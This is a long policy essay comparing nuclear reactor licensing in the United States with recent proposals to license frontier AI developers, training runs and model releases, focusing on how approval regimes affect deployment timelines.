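# Licensing regimes as models for overseeing AI developers, and their effects on deployment timelines

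## What a licence does and how it can change a timetable

A licence is a public authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The authority can attach conditions to the permission and can withdraw it. Reactors, aircraft, medicines and banks all need licences of some kind, and the process is much the same: the company applies first, follows safety rules, and keeps reporting to the government afterwards. Some researchers want governments to do the same for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Others cite American nuclear power as a warning, because reactors there took longer and longer to build and utilities eventually stopped ordering them. Much of the disagreement is about how long a licence delays a project, how it causes the delay, and whether the project would have been late anyway.

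### Licences and the alternatives

A company that needs a licence must wait for officials to approve it, but governments also have gentler tools that let a company proceed without waiting. Under liability, a company can act as it likes but must pay if a victim sues and wins. Under a duty to disclose, it is also free to act but must report what it is doing. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all contain such duties. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when a developer runs a model inside the company, its reports should cover the model's capabilities and uses, the safeguards around it and how the company governs it. Registration requires less, sometimes only a name and a plan, and voluntary testing requires only what the company has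 offered.

A notification requirement can gradually become a licensing requirement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a path on which AI companies first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually, perhaps, wait for approval. The paperwork might look similar throughout, but a slow official holds up the work only when approval is required.

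Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) gives the standard economic account of when to prefer liability and when to prefer regulation. It lists four considerations: whether the authority or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when the company knows its own risks best and has the money to cover a bad outcome. If the worst outcome would cost several times what the company is worth, liability works badly, because any harm beyond the point of bankruptcy costs the owners nothing.

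The possible harm from frontier models may exceed any developer's assets, which favours licensing over liability alone. But Smith (2024) observes in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that expertise in machine learning is in industry and universities and is lacking in the federal government. A regulator who knows less than the applicant may well set the wrong conditions. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that neither liability nor regulation alone brings risk to the right level and that using both is generally better, so there is no reason in principle for a licence to excuse its holder from paying damages.

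### The parts of a licensing regime

Two regimes can both use the word "licence" and have little else in common. They can differ in seven places.

- Who must apply. The duty can fall on a company, a product or an activity. Anyone can tell whether a building is a nuclear reactor, and AI is harder. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, define frontier models by danger as well as capability, as highly capable models that *could* pose severe risks to public safety, and they concede that this is too imprecise for a regulation.
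- At what stage. US aviation rules separate approval of an aircraft's design from approval to manufacture copies of it, a division that *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) offers as a model for AI. Even an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone tests it. Drug companies, by contrast, face their main hurdle just before sale.
- What the applicant must show. One option is compliance with a list of written standards. Another is a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Checking a list is quicker, but somebody has to know enough to write the list. In the 1950s nobody did for reactors, so officials judged each one separately and looked for "reasonable assurance" that it would pose no undue risk, according to Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*.
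- Who decides. It may be a government department or an independent commission, with or without a panel of outside experts to advise it.
- How fast. Some regulators work to a deadline and some do not. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, adopted new rules in November 2026 for cases in which someone contests an application. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes an 18-month schedule for most of the complex cases and a 12-month one for many simpler ones.
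- Who pays. Reviewers' salaries can come out of taxes or out of fees on applicants. The applicant also has to prepare the application, a burden that weighs more on a small firm than on a large one.
- What happens after approval. Licence holders usually owe the regulator reports and must admit inspectors. The regulator may change the rules on them, or revoke the licence, as European bank supervisors can.

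### Five effects on one project

A hypothetical project helps separate the effects of a licence on timing. A company plans to build a chemical plant over four years, spending $250 million a year. The plant's overnight cost, meaning its cost if it could be built instantly and without interest, is therefore $1 billion. The company borrows the whole sum at 8 per cent simple interest. The average dollar is outstanding for two years before the plant opens, which adds $160 million. The company expects the finished plant to be worth $1.3 billion, for a profit of $140 million.

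The first possible delay is the wait for a decision. If the company has spent $20 million on drawings and an application, and the regulator takes a year to approve it, the plant opens a year late. The extra interest is only $1.6 million, because the company has spent little so far. If the company needed that year anyway, to buy land or arrange loans, the review causes no delay.

Extra work affects cost and timing differently. Suppose the regulator approves the plant on condition that it has a second set of emergency pumps, which cost $100 million and take six months to install. The overnight cost rises to $1.1 billion, and the delay is the time spent installing the pumps, which may be worth having.

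Now suppose the regulator thinks of the pumps only in the third year of construction. The company has to tear out $60 million of finished pipework to make room, and the job takes a year. The overnight cost rises by $160 million instead of $100 million, although the neighbours get the same pumps.

Capital can also sit idle, as when a company finishes a plant as designed and then waits a year for the regulator to let it start up. The overnight cost does not change, but the company owes interest on the full $1 billion, so the year costs it at least $80 million, fifty times what the same wait would cost at the drawing stage. *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, applied this logic to a proposal for approving reactor sites years in advance. The site review would take as long as before, but it would happen when delay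 costs far less.

The last effect is that a company may give up before applying. If it foresees the late change to the pumps, the $160 million bill wipes out its expected $140 million gain. A company that learns of the change in year three will probably finish, because it has already spent $750 million that it cannot recover, and another $410 million plus interest still buys a plant worth $1.3 billion. Fear of changing rules can therefore stop more projects than the changes themselves do, and projects stopped this way leave little trace in the records.

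Any statistic on licensing captures some of these effects and misses others. Overnight cost includes extra work and rework but not either kind of waiting. Opening dates reflect all four but don't show which ones caused a delay. A study of completed plants doesn't cover those that companies abandoned or never proposed.

### Why causes are hard to separate

In the decade before 1979, the time needed to plan, license and build an American reactor rose from six or seven years to ten or eleven. Ehrlich tried to find out why by comparing actual dates with target dates for a sample of reactors. The longest delays, over a year on average, came from unexpected falls in electricity demand and from trouble raising money. Safety and environmental questions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission caused the next longest delays, with a median of about six months and a range from zero to two years. Public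 participation, in hearings and outside them, added about six months on average. Ehrlich concluded that licensing reform could affect only about a third of the total delay.

This is a useful corrective to the view that regulators caused all the delay, but the method counts only the time by which a project overran its target. If a utility already expected a long review and included it in the target, that time does not appear as delay. The one-third is therefore a share of the overruns, and it may be a poor guide to what caused the whole rise from six years to eleven. Ehrlich also had to decide whether shaky finances were a separate cause or a symptom of regulation. He cautiously judged that they had more to do with the utilities' general money troubles than with uncertainty about licences. If he was wrong about some of the plants, the regulator's share is higher.

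After 1979 the causes of delay became harder to separate. In March of that year, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The NRC responded with new requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency planning, and public opinion turned against building more plants. Ninety reactors had been under construction four months before the accident, so many of the new requirements applied to plants that were already partly built. Interest rates climbed to post-war highs at about the same time, and demand for electricity fell in 1982. A reactor that opened late in the mid-1980s had been through all of this, so its opening date alone is not enough to tell how much each factor delayed it.

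Every American reactor operating or under active construction in early 1984 had been ordered in 1974 or before, according to *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, so it cannot be the reason orders dried up five years earlier, though it may be part of the reason they never recovered.

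The Office of Technology Assessment found that several utilities had recently met their construction budgets and schedules under the regulations then in force, which suggests that bad management explains much of the overspending and delay at other plants. Regulation may still have contributed. The same study called the regulatory process more unpredictable than necessary, and capable builders may just be better at coping with bad rules.

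### Why the United States split promotion from regulation

The NRC exists because an earlier agency had to both promote nuclear power and regulate it. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run what was then a government monopoly. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC to encourage the industry and protect the public from it, while continuing to make weapons. Officials worried that the United States would lose a "nuclear power race" to the Soviet Union and that heavy regulation would kill the new industry. Walker, the NRC's historian, describes the AEC's duties as in many respects both inseparable and incompatible.

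The conflict appeared as early as 1956, when a group of utilities asked for a permit to build an advanced reactor within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public, but the AEC granted the permit anyway.

A more damaging episode began in late 1970, when researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one. They simulated a broken pipe by letting the cooling water escape, then injected the emergency supply. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was far from conclusive. But utilities were pressing the AEC to license plants faster, and the AEC tried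 to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim cooling requirements, hoping to settle the matter quickly. News of the tests got out, and critics demanded a halt to all licensing. The AEC then held hearings that took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages.

By then critics were comparing the arrangement to "letting the fox guard the henhouse". After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing plants and, presumably, do it faster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History* records that supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed on separating regulation from promotion, though they seem to have hoped for opposite results. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), President Ford signed the law on 11 October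 1974, and the two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975. The NRC took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the promotional work and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

The separation is now under strain. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, and the next month he dismissed one of its commissioners, the first such dismissal in the agency's history, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. His orders also shift significant licensing authority to the Department of Energy. Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* argues that this shift risks recreating the conflict of interest that Congress tried to end in 1974.

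The NRC has begun to let applicants for commercial licences reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, the agency says it will still review every application independently. Reusing data does not by itself put the promoter back in charge of safety. The loss of experienced staff may matter more. One commissioner told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were the most senior, and that interns and fellows would replace them.

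## Proposals to license AI developers and their models

A licence for AI could cover a company, a training run, the release of a finished model, or a company's use of its own model to build the next one. This choice determines when a developer has to wait for approval, and therefore how much a slow official can delay it.

### The first schemes, 2023 and 2024

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. His proposal made licensing a serious topic in Washington, though it left most of the design open.

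Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues suggested licensing the deployment of frontier models and "potentially" their development. They saw licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, alongside an authority that finds and punishes violations. They considered licensing development because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and a model can spread quickly once it exists, so a regulator who first sees it just before release may be too late. They also wanted more options than approval or refusal, since many models might be fit for release with extra safeguards.

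In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued that companies that compare AI's dangers to nuclear ones should have to demonstrate safety before they operate, as nuclear operators do.

The most detailed early scheme is *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) procedure for approving aircraft designs. The scheme has four steps.

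1. A developer that plans to train a model with more computation than a set threshold applies for permission to train. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's capabilities will grow, and lets the regulator verify its security and safety measures.
2. The regulator monitors the training. Estimates of capability at intermediate checkpoints show whether progress is still predictable enough to manage.
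3. While training continues, the regulator writes a list of requirements for this particular model, and the developer plans experiments to meet each one.
4. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If they satisfy the list, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions for lawful use.

Writing the requirements during training saves calendar time, but the developer commits its money before it has seen all of them, like the chemical company whose regulator requires extra pumps in the third year of construction.

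*Certified Safe* acknowledges that a developer might use a model internally without permission, and that the compute threshold might cover models that are safe. It also notes that someone must write requirements that are both specific and complete, and then devise reliable experiments to test each one. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of American drug regulation, and Carson Ezell expanded on this last problem in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Approval works for drugs because the product is well defined and trials can estimate its harms. With frontier AI, it is hard to say what the product is, nobody can put sound probabilities on the worst harms, and many actors shape what a model does. Carpenter and Ezell didn't rule out approval, but they thought regulators should first learn from lighter rules and better testing methods.

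By December 2024, a Senate bill had proposed an AI Safety Review Office to evaluate models for national security risks. The bill would also have prohibited the deployment of risky models. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct.

### Licensing the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should target large developers instead of particular models. Whether a company is covered might depend on how much it spends each year on AI research or computing.

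Their main complaint is about compute thresholds, which identify frontier models by the number of operations used to train them. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that September.

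Counting the operations is also difficult. Regulators have to decide whether the total includes the computing that produced synthetic training data, or a training run that crashed and had to restart. If a covered model discovers a better design and the developer uses it to train a cheaper successor, they also have to decide whether the rule covers the successor. A spending threshold avoids most of these problems. It would also let a regulator examine practices that aren't specific to one model, such as how a company guards its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders.

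Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules should be. Their trigger could work with either a licence or a simple duty to disclose.

### Licensing the release

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require the Commerce Department to define which models are covered. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

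Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA 30 days to assess a model and allow one 30-day extension, as New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation* reported when he announced it. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could deploy anyway if the government failed to finish on time. This is called deemed approval, and it has a precedent in drug law. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to object to a new drug in 1938 and lengthened this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

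The 30-day review period may matter less than what the bill counts as a substantial modification, because developers would also need a review before deploying a model they had substantially modified. A company that shipped six such updates a year would need between 180 and 360 days of review annually, though some reviews might run in parallel. If almost nothing counts as substantial, most models would need only one brief review, and developers would have a reason to ship big changes as a series of small ones.

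Gottheimer wants the review to be compulsory because the White House's scheme, set up by Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, is formally voluntary. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he said it "lacks real teeth".

### Licensing the training run and the next model

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supported disclosure laws in 2025 but called for much stronger regulation in June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that frontier models be tested and audited as aircraft are, and that their release be "blocked or reversed" if they fall short. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the legislative framework that Anthropic published with the essay would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over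 $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency could block or withdraw a model over risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that might speed up the other three.

A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a law that would reach further into companies' internal work. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that they could block internal training as well as releases. Evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as an employee. According to an Associated Press story carried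 by WPXI, another rule would block training or deployment at certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The remaining principle is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a new frontier model to train later ones, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend it. This would be an odd licence condition, because the wait could end without a reviewer finishing anything, and it would not by itself keep the model from customers. The company's researchers would have to use the previous model for two or three months. They would lose little if the new model is only slightly better at research, but a lot if it is far better, which is also the case that worries Amodei most.

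Anthropic already observes a 14-day wait of this kind, with an exemption for safety work. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard, a 60-day review would badly hurt a company that faced it alone. If every American developer had to wait equally, none would fall behind another, but they could lose ground to Chinese developers, since Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months. A two-month wait could use up a sixth to a third of that lead if the rule stopped training, but much less if it only held back a finished model while work on the next one continued.

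### Supervision with an emergency stop

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that would require few approvals. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. Government examiners would then continuously check whether each developer met the standards and followed its own framework, including for models it uses only internally. The examiners would resemble the Federal Reserve's standing teams at the largest banks.

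Under the blueprint, a developer would not need permission for each release, but senior officials named in the law could order it to stop developing or deploying a model, or to recall one. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The blueprint also says that development or deployment should halt during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, so a long dispute could delay a model as much as waiting for a licence would.

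The table compares the schemes. A dash marks a point that the scheme's summary, or the reporting on it, leaves open.

| Proposal | Trigger | Stage | Who decides | Clock | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Planned training above a compute threshold | Before training and again before release | A regulator | — | — |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | A company's yearly spending on AI research or computing | Any of the company's frontier work | — | — | — |
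| American AI Security Act | Models defined by Commerce Department rules | Before release and after substantial changes | NSA | 30 days plus 30, then the developer may deploy | — |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Companies at or near the frontier | Training, internal use and release | Government agencies or testers they license | 60 to 90 days before a model helps build successors | — |
| ARI | 10^26 operations and $100 million a year spent on training | Continuous, including internal use | Federal regulator; named officials in an emergency | Emergency order lapses after 72 hours without a court petition | Fast court ruling, then ordinary appeals |

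Deadlines determine who loses when officials are slow. Under *Certified Safe*, a model stays off the market if the regulator does nothing. If the NSA did nothing, a release would be delayed by 60 days at most. In ARI's scheme, an emergency order lapses in three days if the government's lawyers are not ready, so most of the pressure to act quickly is on the government.

### Laws without an approval gate

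California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers, but none of them requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer must publish its plan for managing severe risks and report serious incidents to the state, but it decides when to release its model. Only Illinois also requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An audit can embarrass a company or expose it to penalties, but the company does not have to pass one before each release.

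The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, takes a similar approach at federal level. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists its duties as publishing information, planning for severe risks, reporting incidents and submitting to review by independent organisations. The legislative draft it came from would also bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, and Congress could renew the ban. Amodei objects to broad bans of this kind and wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can add to.

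Congress may not go beyond disclosure rules for now. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin sees better odds for protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress.

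### Nuclear history as a model and as a warning

Both sides of the licensing debate cite nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and sorts their uses of it into four areas: the early governance of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last has much to do with licensing reactors. The precedents in the other three tend to be bombs, treaties and international inspectors, which are little help in estimating how long a company waits for a permit.

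Hatz argues that even a precedent from a quite different technology can supply a framework for thinking, warn against approaches that failed, or make a radical proposal seem less outlandish. These are reasonable ways to use a precedent in argument, but a scholar can borrow the idea of a reactor licence without examining how licensing affected reactors.

Many opponents of licensing argue that over-regulation killed nuclear power. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen blamed the precautionary principle for stopping the spread of civilian nuclear power, and called this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. According to this argument, regulators kept adding safety requirements, which made reactors so slow and expensive to build that utilities gave up on them. Opponents say the country burned coal and gas instead, and that the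 pollution killed more people than the reactors would have. They argue that an AI licence would hold back new medicines and much else in the same way.

The middle step of this argument is weaker than its advocates suggest. Regulation was only one of several causes of the delays and missing orders, though it may still have been an important one.

I would not dismiss the point about coal, which applies to any regulator. Officials who approve a dangerous product may face a public inquiry, but hardly anyone will blame them for a useful product that nobody built. Officials at an AI agency would face the same lopsided incentive.

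Whether the lesson of nuclear licensing applies to AI depends mostly on how bad the worst case is. Even a severe reactor accident does most of its damage in one region, while the AI proposals are aimed at biological weapons that could threaten millions of people and at systems that escape control. Nuclear history cannot settle whether those dangers are credible. People who believe they are can accept that licensing stifled nuclear power and still want it for AI, because the harm it might prevent is so much larger, while those who find the dangers far-fetched will expect it to stifle a second industry for no benefit.

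ARI's blueprint says that standards must never fall below a level already set, and that regulators may not remove a category of risk on their own. These rules look a lot like regulatory ratcheting, the steady addition of requirements with few ever removed. ARI has two partial answers to this concern. Better safety science could permit looser technical standards as long as the public's margin of safety did not shrink, and the whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

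### Other objections

Some critics doubt that any rule can cover the right models or developers. A fixed compute threshold will catch more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, while missing small models that are unusually capable. Anthropic's proposal would address this by reviewing its criteria at least once a year and eventually defining coverage by capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that regular updates do not fix a bad proxy, and that researchers still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Their own spending test could miss a small company that cheaply builds something dangerous on top of a stolen or freely available model. Proposals also differ in the stage at which they apply. The American AI Security Act applies before release, so a company could run a powerful model internally for a year without triggering a review. ARI's and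 Amodei's proposals both cover internal use, but they would give officials much more access to a company's daily work.

Others fear the regulator more than the developers. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI and not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker. The November essay does emphasise aligning AI, but Amodei's June proposal asked for safeguards against political favour and arbitrary decisions, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026). In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues worry more generally about creating a new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

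The usual remedy for arbitrary power is to bind officials by rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, lists published thresholds, limited timelines, clear outcomes and accountability, and notes that export control thresholds have long been public while the government's test methods have stayed secret. A licence with those features would probably give officials less arbitrary power than the informal pressure they now use. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* complains that under the current informal system nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval.

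Licensing can also protect the companies that already hold licences. Suppose the staff and paperwork cost $20 million a year. That is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, and 4 per cent for one with $500 million. Most of the proposals therefore exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States. An exemption helps a newcomer until it grows too large to qualify, when it must take on the full burden at once. The danger is greater if the industry helps to run the regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and the heads of several rival developers praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, prefer a new expert agency that would also have to encourage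 competition.

Some people think these proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory tests and risk assessments but expects developers to be able to get around them, perhaps by writing one document for the law and another for real use. Amodei replies to those who want a ban that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His answer to Mowshowitz is weaker. If the regulator cannot tell whether a well-written safety assessment is sound, licensing delays deployment without providing much protection.

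The Constitution also limits licensing. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone may speak or publish, and computer code can count as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get an export licence before publishing encryption source code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but allowed the law to restrict it because of what it does when a computer runs it. A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, would cite *Bernstein*, and the government would cite *Corley*. The government's position is stronger when a company only sells access to a model on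 its own servers, because the company is then providing a service rather than publishing anything.

Procedure could matter a great deal if judges treated a release as speech. The Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) and required censors to decide within a short fixed time, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. ARI's 72-hour orders come close to meeting these requirements. The American AI Security Act has the short deadline but would also need to provide for court review.

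In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it settles questions of great economic and political importance. An agency that used an old statute to license frontier AI would therefore probably lose in court. Congress could remove this objection by passing a law that plainly creates the licence, which is one reason the sponsors of these bills want a statute instead of another executive order.

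## How a reactor is licensed in the United States and how long it takes

A company that wants to build and run a power reactor in the United States can choose among three sets of rules in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 50, the oldest, requires a construction permit first and an operating licence later. Part 52 has offered a combined licence since 1989. Part 53, which the NRC adopted in March 2026, is meant for new kinds of reactor. According to the think tank Third Way, 98 per cent of the plants now operating got their licences under Part 50. Two recent projects, TerraPower's Kemmerer plant in Wyoming and X-energy's Long Mott plant in Texas, have used it too.

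### One application from start to finish

The chemical company Dow wants four small gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott to supply electricity and steam to its plant on the Texas coast. Dow and the reactors' designer, X-energy, began discussing them with the NRC in 2018, seven years before applying, according to Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*. Such pre-application talks let a company learn what evidence reviewers will want while design changes are still cheap.

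The company submitted its application on 31 March 2025. NRC staff first check whether an application contains enough information to review, and the NRC accepted this one on 12 May. According to an NRC status letter, some of the data about the site were regional, but the company promised to send local data later.

The safety review is the longest step. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* lists what the staff examine, including the local geology and population, the plant's design, its response to hypothetical accidents, and the emergency plans. The staff do much of this by asking the applicant questions. They issued a plan for auditing the Long Mott application in June 2025, and the company sent additions to its environmental and safety reports over the next few months.

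The staff write up their findings in three stages, according to *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan 2025), written for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a pro-nuclear think tank. A draft safety evaluation may leave large questions open, an advanced one has only minor items left, and the final one goes to the commissioners. The staff finished Long Mott's final evaluation in October 2026, a month early (Kovaleski, *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*).

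Other staff review the environmental effects. For earlier commercial plants, they wrote a full environmental impact statement, which took three to six years, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Clears Long Mott's Environmental Review on a Faster Path*. For Long Mott, they tried a shorter environmental assessment to determine only whether the plant would have significant effects. They would have gone on to a full statement if they had found any, but they found none and finished in under a year.

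The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, also studies each application. In 1956, the AEC overrode the panel's doubts about a reactor near Detroit. One of the panel's subcommittees met to discuss Long Mott on 15 September 2026, according to NRC's *ACRS New Reactors Subcommittee* (2026).

The NRC must hold a hearing before it can issue a construction permit, even if nobody objects. Finan cites an Idaho National Laboratory study that found these hearings typically delayed a licence by about six months and achieved little. In 2024 the commissioners decided to rely mostly on written material and aim to finish hearings in about eight weeks. The hearing for Hermes 2, a small test reactor, took ten weeks under the new procedure, compared with about four months for its predecessor, Hermes 1.

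A contested hearing is a separate procedure that takes place only if someone challenges the application. The challenger must have a direct interest in the outcome and raise at least one specific objection, called a contention, supported by facts or expert opinion. A board of administrative judges decides which contentions to admit and then hears evidence on them, which can take a year or more. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC reschedules oral arguments for Long Mott* (2025) reports that a government shutdown pushed the board's first session on the Long Mott challenges from October to December 2025. The board scheduled another for February 2026.

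The NRC approved the construction permit on 9 November 2026. Dow still needs an operating licence before it can load fuel, and it has not decided whether to build the plant.

### Steps that can overlap

The NRC already runs its safety and environmental reviews at the same time. Until recently, though, managers, lawyers and the advisory committee waited their turn to review the staff's work, and Finan estimates that their reviews sometimes took about a third of the schedule. For Kemmerer, the NRC had them work in parallel while the staff finished the safety evaluation. This cut the planned gap between the advanced and final evaluations from nine months to four, and helped cut the whole schedule from 27 months to 19. At Clinch River in Tennessee, where the NRC had already approved the site, the planned gap was one month and the whole schedule was just under 17 months.

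Other steps have to wait because the advisory committee needs a nearly complete evaluation to read, and the commissioners need the final safety and environmental documents to decide. The company cannot start safety-related construction until it has the permit. The NRC may let it do other work on the site earlier, but the company has to restore the land if the NRC refuses the permit.

TerraPower reduced this problem by designing its plant with the reactor and the power-generating equipment in separate areas. Wyoming approved all the work outside the NRC's jurisdiction in January 2025, more than a year before the NRC approved the reactor, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026).

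### What the combined licence and Part 53 change

Under Part 50, a company can apply for a construction permit with only a preliminary design. To issue the permit, the NRC must find "reasonable assurance" that the company will resolve the remaining safety questions by the time construction ends (NRC, *US SFR Owner, LLC; Kemmerer Power Station, Unit 1; Construction Permit*, 2026). The company completes the design while it builds, then submits a final safety report and applies for the operating licence. Opponents can then request another hearing, at the stage when a refusal or a demand for changes costs the company most.

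The combined licence moves most of these questions to the beginning. The application must contain essentially everything an operating licence would require, plus a list of inspections and tests, with the results that count as passing. Once the plant is built, the NRC checks it against the list, and opponents can get a hearing only on whether it passes. An applicant can also rely on a site or standard design the NRC has already approved, and opponents cannot reopen the questions settled in those approvals.

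The drawback is that the company needs a nearly finished design before it applies. Developers of new kinds of reactors rarely have one, and Finan notes that first-of-a-kind projects have been moving back to Part 50.

Part 53 changes what applicants must show more than it changes the order of the steps. The older rules, Parts 50 and 52, contain many detailed requirements written for reactors cooled by ordinary water. Congress asked for an alternative in 2019, and Part 53 lets developers propose safety measures suited to their own technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). Probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely various accidents are and how much harm they would do, mostly supplements other evidence under the older rules. Under Part 53, it is central to deciding which equipment matters for safety and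 how to plan for emergencies and security, according to *Navigating Nuclear: What Part 53 Previews For Future Rulemakings* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates.

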